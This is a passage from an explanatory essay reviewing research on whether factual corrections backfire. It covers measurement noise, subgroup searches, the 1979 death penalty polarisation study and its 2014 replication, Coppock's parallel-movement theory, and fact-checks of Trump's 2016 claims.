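Erratic answers almost automatically produce more rises, so the correlation cannot prove that noise explains the backfires other researchers have published. The 2020 review provides more direct evidence. It found reports of backfire for 37% of single-question measures, but for only 8% of measures that combined several questions, which tend to be more reliable.

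Noise also has a systematic effect called regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, because the extreme answer was partly chance. If the average and spread of answers stay the same and a correction lowers everyone's belief by the same amount, then on average:

*second rating = average + reliability × (first rating − average) − effect of the correction*

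Suppose the average belief in a false claim is 6 out of 10 and a correction lowers everyone's belief by one point. The table shows the expected later answers of people who first answered 2 or 10, using the two levels of reliability from a simulation in the 2020 review.

| Reliability | First rating | Second rating, no correction | Second rating, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
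| 0.40 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 9.4 | 8.4 |

With the unreliable question, the correction appears to backfire by 1.4 points among people who first answered 2, although it worked as well on them as on everyone else. With the reliable question, their belief falls. Among people who first answered 10, the unreliable question makes the correction look far more effective than it was.

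Zachary Horne and colleagues tested several messages on 315 adults, including a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism, and found no backfire overall. The people who already liked vaccines most became less favourable, while those who liked them least improved the most, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning would predict. Horne and colleagues attributed the apparent backfire to regression to the mean, which may also explain some of the sceptics' improvement.

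A randomly assigned comparison group removes this bias because its answers drift in the same way. Chance differences between the groups remain, and noisy questions make them larger, especially in small samples.

### Searching through subgroups

Nearly all reports that corrections backfire among people whose worldview they threaten are based on a subgroup of participants rather than everyone in the experiment. This would make sense if only some people feel threatened, but testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to show backfire by chance.

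By convention, researchers call a result significant if a result at least as extreme would occur at most 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Half of these false positives will be in the direction of backfire, so a useless correction has a 2.5% chance of seeming to backfire in any one group. If a researcher checks 20 separate groups, the chance of at least one false backfire is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real subgroups overlap, which changes the exact figure, and a correction that works will produce fewer false backfires. But researchers can often choose how to divide people into groups and which of several outcomes to report, which can make false backfires more likely.

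Swire-Thompson and colleagues found an apparent backfire in their second experiment. Three weeks after being corrected, people believed the Marmite claim more than the other group had at the start. The difference was statistically significant on its own, but not after adjusting for the 21 claims tested.

The subgroups in which corrections and other messages have reportedly backfired have little in common. They include parents with unfavourable attitudes to vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, Sarah Palin's better-informed supporters, and right-wing participants who were paying attention. The studies also measured different outcomes, including agreement with a claim, plans to vaccinate, and the use of a false claim in later reasoning. If one psychological process caused all these results, backfire ought to appear in the same kinds of people more than once.

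This criticism of the flu study is a little unfair. Nyhan and Reifler expected people worried about side effects to resist the correction, and they measured no other attitude to vaccines beforehand, so they had few subgroups to search. The small sample and Haglin's failure to replicate the result are stronger reasons to doubt it.

### Where messages may still push people the wrong way

Some reversals are probably real, but most concern attitudes or behaviour. The best evidence is for reversals caused by group cues. In the Covid-19 experiments described earlier, endorsements by Trump, Obama and Biden made some people less willing to be vaccinated. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites evidence that telling people about energy-saving norms can work on liberals but backfire on conservatives. The paper offers a model in which people want to express their real attitudes but also want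 to avoid looking extreme compared with those around them. In this model, learning what others think can, under some conditions, move the attitudes people express in the unexpected direction.

The case that group cues make factual corrections backfire is weaker. In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Briony Swire and colleagues corrected false statements from Trump's campaign and varied who supplied the correction. The source mattered less than they had expected, and average belief in the false statements stayed below its starting level. Republicans who did not support Trump seemed to respond best when the correction came from a Republican, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards and called for replication.

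The case for backfire from climate messages is weaker. Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet reported in 2012 that Republicans became less supportive of policies to limit climate change after reading about its possible effects on health. In a study of how to frame the issue for Republicans, Jack Zhou (2016) reported a similar effect among those with a high interest in politics. These results are plausible, because people who suspect they are being won over to the other side's policy may well become more opposed to it. But they concern persuasion in general rather than corrections. Sippitt left Hart and Nisbet's study out of the Full Fact review because it presented unwelcome information without rebutting a particular false claim.

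Other framing effects have been hard to repeat. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication of one such study, instead found some reversal among people on the left, whose intentions to help the environment fell. The researchers acknowledged that poor measurement could explain this. In the climate result closest to a backfire in belief, which *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* also cites, information about the scientific consensus on global warming backfired among strong supporters of unregulated markets.

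People may also react against a message that seems to limit their freedom of choice, which psychologists call reactance. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports that a health label from a highly credible source, meant to reduce purchases from hospital vending machines, increased them. Reactance was one of three explanations the researchers considered. The increase occurred only for card payments at the machine in the emergency department, where people may have been irritated after a long wait. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, short videos that warned people about manipulation techniques made them slightly more willing to share some manipulative posts. The researchers mention reactance, but also suggest that the videos may have overloaded or confused viewers. Neither study tested a correction, so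 the case that reactance strengthens false beliefs is still mostly theoretical.

Distrust of the person making the correction may better explain apparent backfire. For their third experiment, Prike and colleagues chose two denials that a separate group of people had rated as suspicious and two rated as fairly believable. In the suspicious ones, a city spokesperson denied that a new stadium had caused a budget deficit, and a footballer's agent denied that the player had failed a drug test. When the 276 participants explained the events in their own words, the suspicious denials made them more likely to give the denied cause. One participant wrote that the city had denied the stadium was to blame, "so it is probably due to the sports arena".

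This is a real reversal in how people reasoned, but it may not be irrational, since the spokesperson had an obvious motive to lie. It also depended on how responses were measured. When the same participants answered on rating scales, the suspicious denials had no detectable effect, while the believable ones reduced reliance on the false cause. Written answers may exaggerate backfire because people who have read nothing about a stadium hardly ever mention one, so their scores start near the bottom and can only go up.

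## The death penalty studies: biased ratings without hardened beliefs

The idea that unwelcome evidence hardens people's views is much older than the research on corrections. Guess and Coppock trace it to 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues noticed "several boomerangs upon people who resented what they read or heard" during a presidential campaign. In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence and concluded that it had pushed their views further apart.

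The paper's title names two separate results. Biased assimilation means rating evidence for one's own view as better than equally good evidence against it. Attitude polarisation means that the attitudes and beliefs of opposed groups move further apart after they see the same evidence. Researchers have easily reproduced the biased ratings, but they find polarisation mostly when they ask people how much they think their views have changed.

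### Forty-eight students and two invented studies

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class and picked 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half in favour of the death penalty (the proponents) and half against it (the opponents). Each student then read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared states before and after they adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding was always paired with the better method.

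For each study, students first read a card that gave only the result, then rated how far it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the method, some criticisms and a reply to the critics. Students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, also from −8 to 8. They explained their ratings in a short essay and reported once more how far their views had changed.

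Proponents rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher for quality than the other study, and 3.2 points higher for persuasiveness. Opponents preferred the study that found no deterrent effect, by 1.8 points for quality and 2.2 for persuasiveness. But they gave it an average of only −0.3 for quality and 0.1 for persuasiveness, so their bias was mainly harshness toward the other study, which they rated −2.1 on both questions.

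Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for ways to refute them, and end up judging them weaker. This explains the biased ratings well. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that similar arguing back causes backfire, so it was natural to expect biased ratings and hardened beliefs to occur together.

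The students' own reports seemed to confirm this. After reading everything, proponents said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Their reported beliefs about deterrence moved apart by similar amounts. The researchers concluded that social science research on such issues will "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

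### Why the reported changes are misleading

Every student read both studies, and the researchers varied only the order and the methods. Because no group read evidence on only one side, or no evidence at all, the researchers could not tell what effect the evidence had. The students might have reported the same changes after just thinking and writing about the death penalty.

The researchers also relied on students to judge how much their own views had changed. A proponent who has just read an irritating study may report being "more in favour" to say that the study was unconvincing, or to restate the original opinion. People are probably also not very good at remembering exactly what they thought half an hour ago.

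The published averages show how these two problems combine. Suppose each camp has a lean, meaning a change it reports whichever study it has just read, and suppose each study also pulls readers towards its own finding by the same amount. Then:

*reported change after the study favouring the death penalty = lean + pull*

*reported change after the study against it = lean − pull*

Adding the two gives twice the lean and cancels out the pull, so the totals that the researchers presented as polarisation don't measure the effect of the evidence.

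When students had seen only the result cards, proponents reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty after the favourable study and 0.7 points away from it after the unfavourable one. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards it and 0.9 points away. Both camps said they had moved in the direction of each study, by an average of 1.0 point for proponents and 0.65 for opponents. But each camp's two shifts add up to +0.6 for proponents and −0.5 for opponents, which look like polarisation.

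After the second card, the direction of a study's finding no longer made much difference to how students said their views had changed. Proponents reported moving 0.8 points in favour after the favourable study and 0.7 after the unfavourable one, while opponents reported moving 0.9 and 0.8 points against. The proponents' shift after the unfavourable study can therefore hardly be a backlash against its finding. Either the students had become more extreme for some other reason, or they were describing their opinions rather than a change in them.

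Later researchers tried to settle this by asking people for their opinions before and after reading and calculating the change. Guess and Coppock list five sets of replications and report that none using this direct measure found attitude polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarisation in people's own reports of how their views on the death penalty had changed. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao looked at individual changes and separated people who went from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and formed an opinion. Only the first pattern counts as genuine polarisation, and they found it to be "real but infrequent".

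Before-and-after measures, however, could hide some real polarisation. The Stanford researchers deliberately chose people with strong opinions, whose second answers would tend to be milder through regression to the mean and who had little room left on the scale to become more extreme. An occasional move to an extreme position could also be noise. A randomly assigned comparison group deals with these problems better than asking a different question does.

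### The replication with a comparison group

In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online, using the original materials, which Kuhn and Lao had kept. They changed little except the dates and the style of the graphs. In one report, the fictitious researchers Palmer and Crandall compare ten pairs of neighbouring states. In eight of the pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate. Critics object that other pairs might have given the opposite result. Palmer and Crandall respond with ten new pairs, and seven of these show the same pattern.

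Of 1,659 people who took a first survey on Mechanical Turk, 933 held clear and consistent views, and 683 of them took part in the main experiment. One group of 118 read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had. The table compares the two studies. A positive number means a response in favour of the death penalty, or of the study that supports it.

| | Stanford students, 1979 | Online participants, 2014 |
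| --- | --- | --- |
| Proponents: gap in quality ratings | +3.1 | +3.24 |
| Proponents: gap in persuasiveness ratings | +3.2 | +4.10 |
| Opponents: gap in quality ratings | −1.8 | −2.81 |
| Opponents: gap in persuasiveness ratings | −2.2 | −2.22 |
| Proponents: total reported change in attitude | +1.5 | +2.58 |
| Opponents: total reported change in attitude | −1.7 | −3.06 |

The replication found almost the same biased ratings 35 years later, in a quite different group of people. It also found even more self-reported polarisation than the 1979 study, perhaps because participants answered with online sliders instead of on paper. These two results alone would seem to fully confirm the 1979 study.

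But Guess and Coppock had also assigned people at random to five other combinations of reports. They wrote inconclusive reports ("null") as well as reports that the death penalty reduces crime ("pro") or increases it ("con"). Each participant read two reports: two pro, one pro and one null, one pro and one con, two null, one con and one null, or two con. Everyone then answered the same two questions as in the first survey, rating from 1 to 7 how far they favoured the death penalty and how sure they were that it reduces crime.

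Guess and Coppock summarised the results with a regression, which they ran separately for proponents and opponents:

*final answer = b₀ + b₁ × (number of pro reports) + b₂ × (number of con reports) + b₃ × (1 if both reports were null)*

They counted the mixed pair of one pro and one con report as zero pro reports and zero con reports, which makes it the baseline. The coefficient *b₁* is the average effect of one extra pro report, and *b₂* is that of one extra con report, after adjusting for people's earlier answers and characteristics such as age and education. The total effect of seeing two pro reports instead of two con reports is therefore 2 × *b₁* − 2 × *b₂*. For proponents' beliefs about deterrence, this is 2 × 0.12 − 2 × (−0.36) = 0.96 points. For opponents, it is 2 × 0.31 − 2 × (−0.20) = 1.02 points.

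| Outcome | Camp | Each pro report | Each con report | From two con to two pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | Proponents | +0.12 | −0.36 | 0.96 |
| | Opponents | +0.31 | −0.20 | 1.02 |
| Support for the death penalty | Proponents | +0.015 | −0.326 | 0.68 |
| | Opponents | +0.068 | −0.042 | 0.22 |

Both camps' beliefs moved by about one point out of seven towards whatever evidence they read. Proponents became less sure that the death penalty is a deterrent after reading con reports, and opponents became surer after reading pro reports. Both changes were statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction from what we would see if the evidence had hardened people's views.

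The reports that moved beliefs most were the ones people tended to rate worst. A con report lowered proponents' belief by 0.36 points, while a pro report raised it by only 0.12. Opponents also moved more after reports that contradicted their view. This may be partly because people near the end of a scale have more room to move back than to go further, and Guess and Coppock did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a poor rating means the evidence had no effect.

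Attitudes moved less, especially among opponents. Their support for the death penalty hardly changed even as they came to think it was more of a deterrent. People who consider executions wrong in themselves have little reason to support them, even if they come to believe executions deter crime.

The one-point figure compares people who read two pro reports with people who read two con reports. A single unwelcome report changed beliefs by about a third of a point. The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. People who read two inconclusive reports believed in deterrence about 0.3 points less than people who read the mixed pair, perhaps because they took a failure to find an effect as a sign that there was none. Compared with the inconclusive pair, two con reports lowered proponents' belief by about 0.44 points, and two pro reports raised opponents' belief by about 0.92.

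Everyone in this experiment read something, so it cannot rule out that taking part made both camps a little more extreme whatever they read. It does show that the content of the reports did not drive them apart. Guess and Coppock got the same result when they compared self-reported changes across the randomly assigned groups, which suggests that the missing comparison group was the more serious of the two flaws in the 1979 study.

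Backlash also could have appeared in this experiment, because participants held strong views and had every opportunity to argue back when they read detailed criticisms of each report and wrote about its quality. However, the biased ratings are averages for the 118 people who read the mixed pair, while the effects on belief come from comparing all six groups. Both results cover the same camps, but they come from different sets of people, so we cannot tell from them whether the people who rated a report most harshly were also the ones it moved least.

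### Gun control and the minimum wage

Guess and Coppock published the death penalty experiment with two others. In the gun control experiment, graphs against gun control had no detectable effect on people's views on specific policies. But when participants were asked a simpler question, whether they supported stricter gun laws, the graphs lowered support from 69% to 62%. Guess and Coppock label this measure a belief in their table of averages, but a question about which laws people want measures an attitude. Among people who had supported stricter laws beforehand, 93% of those who saw no graphs still did. The graphs against gun control lowered this by 7 or 8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers adjusted the figures. They made little difference among people who already opposed stricter laws.

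The minimum wage experiment used videos, which are closer to ordinary political argument than tables of murder rates. The 1,170 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, each watched two videos. Some watched the video blogger John Green or the former labour secretary Robert Reich argue for raising the minimum wage, and some watched an actor or the economist Antony Davies argue against raising it. Others watched videos on dull details of state wage law. The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour at the time.

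Among people who supported raising the minimum wage, watching two critical videos rather than one on each side lowered their preferred wage by $1.70. Among opponents, watching two supportive videos raised it by $0.60, though this estimate was less certain. Some videos mentioned particular wages, which could have influenced the figures people gave, so the researchers also asked how far people favoured a rise on a scale from 1 to 7. Supporters moved down 0.48 points after critical videos, and opponents moved up 0.77 points after supportive ones.

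Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock measured six outcomes. For each, they estimated how evidence on each side affected people in each camp, which gave 24 estimates. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of those were statistically significant. In the remaining case, supporters of gun control who saw the graphs against it became very slightly more supportive in their policy views, but the change was smaller than its standard error.

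The researchers calculated that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same people answered both questions in each experiment, so the estimates are not independent. Half of the estimates also concern evidence that people already agreed with, where nobody expected a backlash. Of the 12 estimates for unwelcome evidence, 11 showed views moving in the direction of the evidence, and seven were statistically significant. This still strongly supports the view that backlash is unusual.

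### Backfires hidden in an average

Because an average can hide individual backfires, Guess and Coppock tried two methods of finding them.

The researchers first looked at how widely answers were spread. If most people move towards the evidence but a few move sharply away from it, opinions should be more spread out in the group that saw it. The spread did not change detectably in the gun control experiment. In the death penalty experiment, one comparison suggested a change, but it disappeared after the researchers allowed for the number of tests. But in the minimum wage experiment, the preferred wages of people who watched Reich and Davies had a standard deviation of $4.28, compared with $2.77 among people who watched the dull videos. Some of the people who watched Reich and Davies may have reacted against one of the speakers, or everyone may have moved in the right direction but some much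 further than others.

An unchanged spread doesn't rule out backfire either, since backfire can occur even when the spread shrinks. Suppose half of a group rate a false claim at 2 out of 7, half rate it at 6, and a correction brings everyone to 3. The average falls from 4 to 3 and the spread disappears, but the correction has backfired on the half who started at 2.

The second method used a statistical model to predict each participant's response from all their measured characteristics, such as party, ideology and strength of opinion. The model predicted a move towards the evidence for 93% of people shown evidence in favour of a policy and 77% of those shown evidence against it. For the rest, it predicted a move away from the evidence, but none of these predicted effects was clearly different from zero. The model can only detect backfires associated with a measured characteristic, so it will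 miss people who backfire because of a bad mood or a dislike of economists.

The same limits apply to nearly all the experiments on corrections. The description of Coppock's published book calls the backfire response "rare to nonexistent", but averages can support only "rare". Guess and Coppock suspect that backlash became famous partly because a researcher who finds it can announce a clear result, while one who doesn't is left uncertain.

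### The claim that people move in parallel

Coppock developed these results into a general theory, beginning with a dissertation based on 20 survey experiments, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016). The theory is that people in opposing groups respond to the same information by changing their opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount. The groups still disagree afterward, so their opinions form parallel lines on a graph.

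The shifts are small. Coppock estimates that an opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moves opinion by about five percentage points. Ten days later, between a third and a half of that effect remains, or roughly two points. In the only experiment that followed people for 30 days, the effect had faded somewhat by the tenth day but no further by the thirtieth.

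Individual experiments vary a good deal around these averages. In the flat-tax experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), 80% of the effect on Republicans and 58% of the effect on Democrats remained after ten days among people recruited online. Among policy professionals, less than half remained in either party. Guess and Coppock also found smaller but lasting effects after ten days in the death penalty and minimum wage experiments, so there was no sign of a delayed backlash.

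Coppock distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the theory. He acknowledges that the strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. The weak form is that information never moves two groups in opposite directions. He writes that a single statistical test showing such a split would refute it, but that can't be quite right, because anyone who runs enough tests will find a few backlashes by chance. Guess and Coppock found one among people who considered gun control unimportant, who became more supportive of it after seeing evidence against it. The estimate was only weakly significant, and was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests, so they reasonably set it aside.

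Some political scientists dispute even the weak form. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge had people read arguments on both sides of affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against the claims they disliked and uncritically accepted those they liked. Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes polarised as a result, especially among people with the strongest views. Coppock accepts that people evaluate arguments this way but objects that the evidence for backlash rests on weak research designs.

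Theorists also dispute whether polarisation, if it did occur, would prove bias. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, examined when it could arise without bias, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that it is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

### Parallel movement outside experiments

The critics who discussed Coppock's book in 2023 mostly accepted that backlash is uncommon, but they were less sure what the theory implies for politics outside experiments. Diana Mutz asked how people could reach a consensus if both sides always move by the same amount. Jamie Druckman replied that the original gap would remain. Andrew Little added that the gap could grow if the two sides see different information, as they often do. Coppock similarly attributes the original disagreement to the groups receiving different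 information and different cues about what people like them think.

John Sides pointed out that many American opinions have not moved in parallel. Coppock's draft includes one example of opinions that did and one of opinions that did not. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2019 in all 25 social groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. On abortion, Republicans and Democrats held almost identical views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. Coppock suggests that arguments may have dominated the marriage debate and group cues the abortion debate. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock, 2025) confirms that learning a party's position raises support for a policy among its own voters and lowers it among the other side's.

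This explanation is plausible, but if any trend that isn't parallel can be attributed to cues, the theory could become hard to refute. Polls over several decades can't settle the question, because different people answer each time and people may switch parties because of their views on abortion. Druckman mentioned better evidence, a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and two colleagues in which people remained just as open to persuasive messages when their party's leader took the opposite position.

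Sides also asked whether two groups are moving in parallel if one moves two or three times as far as the other. He thought motivated reasoning might be holding the slower group back. Coppock replies that it can be surprisingly hard to say which group moved further. On same-sex marriage, Democrats' support rose by 28 percentage points and Republicans' by 16, but relative to where each party started, Republicans' support grew more, by 76% compared with 65%. This is a fair warning about comparing sizes, but a less satisfying answer when the slower group hardly moves, as with opponents' support for the death penalty.

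Druckman objected that Coppock had shown that backlash is rare, but not that people reason impartially. The experiments did not measure or vary people's motives. They also did not let participants choose what to read, and people may protect their opinions mainly by avoiding unwelcome information. Coppock largely concedes the point about motives. In the 2019 draft, he writes of the link between information and attitudes, "I know whether, but I don't know how". The biased ratings are good evidence that people do not judge evidence impartially.

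It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real arguments. Sides cited earlier work suggesting that effects are smaller in field experiments than in surveys, where participants have little choice but to read the message. Guess and Coppock, whose participants read calm descriptions of research, had already speculated that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other and have come to distrust whatever the other says.

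## The 2016 crime fact-check: judged unfair, yet believed

If unwelcome facts ever harden beliefs, they should do so late in a bitter election campaign, when people feel most loyal to their side. In autumn 2016, during Donald Trump's campaign against Hillary Clinton, Nyhan and Reifler joined Porter and Wood, their main challengers on backfire, to test fact-checks of Trump. Their paper, *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, reports that the fact-checks made Trump supporters' beliefs more accurate. These supporters also thought less of an article that contained a fact-check, but their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

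### Five versions of the news

In his speech accepting the Republican nomination that July, Trump described an America overrun by violent crime. Journalists replied that crime had fallen a long way since the early 1990s. When they pressed Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, he questioned the FBI's statistics. He also suggested that nobody could trust the FBI, because it had not recommended charging Clinton over her emails.

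The researchers built their first experiment from this exchange. On 30 September they surveyed 1,203 people through the polling company Morning Consult and 2,983 on Mechanical Turk, and gave each person one of five articles at random:

- **Control.** An article about birdwatching.
- **Uncorrected claim.** A news article, adapted from CNN, that summarised what Trump had said about crime.
- **Fact-check.** The same article with a passage citing federal figures, which said that violent crime had fallen "dramatically and consistently" and that the homicide rate in 2015 was half that of 1991.
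- **Denial.** The fact-checked article with Manafort's rejection of the statistics.
- **Denial and attack on the FBI.** The same again, with Manafort's suggestion that the FBI was not to be trusted.

Participants then said how they thought the crime rate had changed over the previous ten years, on a five-point scale where higher numbers meant more crime. They also rated how accurate and how fair the article was, how accurate federal crime statistics are, and how favourably they viewed Trump. The analysis covers the 990 people from Morning Consult and 2,430 from Mechanical Turk who had said beforehand that they supported Trump or Clinton.

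### Beliefs and ratings among Trump supporters

Trump's claim alone did not change his supporters' beliefs. In the Morning Consult sample, their average belief was 4.17 whether they had read about birds or about crime, probably because many already thought crime was rising. Among those who read the fact-check, the average was 3.31, almost the same as among Clinton supporters who read the uncorrected article.

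The table shows the effect of adding the fact-check to the article, among Trump supporters only. "n.s." marks a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Scale | Morning Consult | Mechanical Turk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that crime has risen | 5 points | −0.86 | −0.97 |
| Article is accurate | 4 points | −0.17 (n.s.) | −0.21 |
| Article is fair | 4 points | −0.24 | −0.30 |
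| Federal crime statistics are accurate | 4 points | −0.33 | −0.11 (n.s.) |
| Favourability towards Trump | 5 points | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) |

Belief fell by more than a fifth of the scale, while the ratings fell by roughly a tenth or less. A backfire would have raised belief, making the first row positive. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters' average rating of the article's accuracy fell from 2.8 to 2.7, still above the middle of the scale, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they denounced it.

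Clinton supporters' beliefs moved in the same direction as Trump supporters', by 0.61 points in one sample and 0.92 in the other, but their ratings of the article rose. They rated it more accurate with the fact-check than without it, by 0.40 points in the Morning Consult sample and 0.65 on Mechanical Turk, and fairer by 0.26 and 0.56. These gains in perceived accuracy were larger than the losses among Trump supporters, so the fact-check would have raised the average accuracy rating in an audience split evenly between the two camps and lowered it in an audience of Trump supporters.

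This is better evidence than the death penalty experiment provided, because people in every group that read about crime answered both kinds of question, whereas the biased ratings in the death penalty experiment came from only one of the six groups. The results are still averages, so they cannot show whether the people who most resented the article also learned from it. The researchers also could not test whether Trump's most ardent supporters reacted differently, because they asked how people felt about him only after the article.

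The fact-check compared 2015 with 1991, but the question was about the last ten years, so someone could accept that crime had halved since 1991 and still think it had risen recently. If anything, this mismatch should have made the fact-check look less effective than it was.

### What Manafort's attack changed

Manafort's denial of the FBI's numbers weakened the correction but did not cancel it. In both samples, the fact-check kept between 60% and 70% of its original effect on Trump supporters' beliefs. Also accusing the FBI of political bias made little further difference. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters who read only the denial averaged 3.62, and those who also read the accusation averaged 3.65.

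Some evidence suggests that the denial protected Trump supporters' beliefs more than Clinton supporters'. The correction moved Trump supporters significantly less than Clinton supporters in two of four tests when the comparison group had read about birdwatching, but the two camps did not differ significantly when it had read the uncorrected article. In the Morning Consult sample, the choice of comparison group matters partly because Clinton supporters who read Trump's claim became a little less inclined to think crime was rising. They may have been responding to a group cue, but the change was not quite significant and hardly appeared in the Mechanical Turk sample.

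Manafort's attack reduced the fact-check's effect on belief by a third or more, but it changed the ratings much less. Trump supporters rated the article less fair when it included a fact-check, by about the same amount whether or not Manafort disputed it. Their trust in federal crime statistics was somewhat lower when he did, while Clinton supporters, if anything, trusted the statistics slightly more. If the ratings simply reflected how far people had been persuaded, the attack should have changed them along with beliefs.

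The researchers had also expected people to accept the figures but explain them in politically convenient ways. For example, a Trump supporter who now thought crime had fallen might credit tougher policing and longer prison sentences. They found no evidence of this.

### The night of the debate

By late September, people might already have seen fact-checks of a speech from July, so the second experiment tested a claim within hours. The researchers recruited 1,546 people on Mechanical Turk, told them to watch the first presidential debate on 26 September, and surveyed them as soon as it ended.

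All participants read a statement in which Trump said that jobs were fleeing to Mexico and that thousands were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A randomly chosen half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in the past year. All participants then said whether unemployment there had gone up or down over the last few years. On a five-point scale, the fact-check lowered belief that unemployment had risen by 0.34 points among Clinton supporters and 0.54 among Trump supporters. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that Trump supporters resisted the correction.

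Five days later, the fact-check had not detectably changed how favourably people viewed Trump or whether they planned to vote for him, but his supporters were less likely to say that he had won the debate. Nyhan and colleagues call this decline slight, though the estimate is a fall of 0.15 on what seems to be a scale from 0 to 1, which is not trivial. The result may be unreliable, because only 527 people were left in the survey and several outcomes were tested. Still, it would make sense for a fact-check of a debate to affect people's verdict on the debate more than their choice of president.

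Both experiments tested only claims by Trump, so they cannot show how Clinton supporters would have reacted to a correction of her claims. Trump was also notorious for exaggeration, so his supporters may have been more willing to believe that a particular claim was wrong and more used to supporting him anyway.

### Ten cents for an honest answer

Nobody paid the participants in these experiments to answer accurately, so some Trump supporters may have said crime was rising just to show their loyalty. In *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, Khanna and Sood (2017) measured how common such answers are and what happens to people's ratings when they have a reason to be honest.

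Participants read about an invented study of whether cities that ban people from carrying concealed handguns have less crime. One version of the results looked like this:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the data count against bans, though a hurried reader who sees the 223 would conclude that they work. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the answer. The table then disappeared, and participants had to say which conclusion it supported. The researchers waited until this point to offer about half of them, chosen at random, an extra ten cents for the correct answer, so the money could affect what people reported but not how carefully they had read.

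Without payment, 41% of people who favoured a ban gave the correct answer when it was unwelcome, compared with 56% when it was welcome. Payment raised the 41% to 57%, which closed the gap. Some of these people had apparently worked out the unwelcome result but reported the other one, or had guessed in favour of their own side. Payment made no difference among people who opposed a ban, with 43% giving the correct unwelcome answer without it and 40% with it. A later experiment with a broader sample found the same pattern, though the effect of payment on people who favoured a ban was smaller and less certain.

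Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how well done and how convincing the study was. Without payment, they rated it 0.08 points higher when they liked its result than when they did not. With payment, the gap was 0.42 points, and among paid participants who answered correctly, it was more than one point in both camps. Khanna and Sood describe this as "a whack-a-mole nature to bias", since reducing bias in people's answers seemed to increase it in their judgements of the study. Nyhan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people saw the study as less fair. That is a reasonable paraphrase, although neither question mentioned fairness.

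There is only weak evidence that people who have to admit an unwelcome fact judge its source more harshly as a result. The difference between the gaps of 0.08 and 0.42 is less than 1.5 times its standard error. The gap also grew by about the same amount among people who opposed a ban, even though payment had not made them any more willing to report the unwelcome result. People who answered correctly may also have differed from the others in many ways, including how critically they read studies in general.

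Participants in the experiment also said what a table showed, not whether they believed gun bans reduce crime. Someone can read a table correctly and still think the study behind it is rubbish. In the crime experiment, people said what they thought had happened to crime, and their answers still moved by almost a full point.

### Why changing a belief may not change an attitude

Trump supporters changed their minds about crime but not, as far as anyone could measure, about Trump. A simple model helps to explain this:

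*change in attitude = change in belief × weight of that belief in the attitude*

The weight is how far the attitude moves when the belief moves by one point. If someone supports a candidate because of party loyalty, positions on abortion and taxes, and dislike of the opponent, their belief about the trend in violent crime has a weight close to zero. A large change in that belief then barely changes their support, much as happened among opponents of the death penalty.

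Under the model, the crime experiment could detect a change in Trump supporters' favourability only if the belief about crime carried a lot of weight. The estimated change in the Morning Consult sample had a standard error of 0.14, so only a change of about 0.27 points or more would have been significant. Since belief fell by 0.86 points, the weight would have had to be at least about 0.3, and on Mechanical Turk at least a quarter. Few single facts can matter that much to how people feel about a presidential candidate. Across both samples and the three versions of the fact-check, five of the six estimates for Trump supporters were slightly negative, so the results are compatible with a small loss of support as well as with none.

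A fact-check could also affect favourability by showing people that their candidate had misled them. That seems to have mattered little here, perhaps because Trump's supporters had already made allowances for being misled. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that corrections might do more damage to less familiar politicians, or to candidates who are corrected repeatedly.

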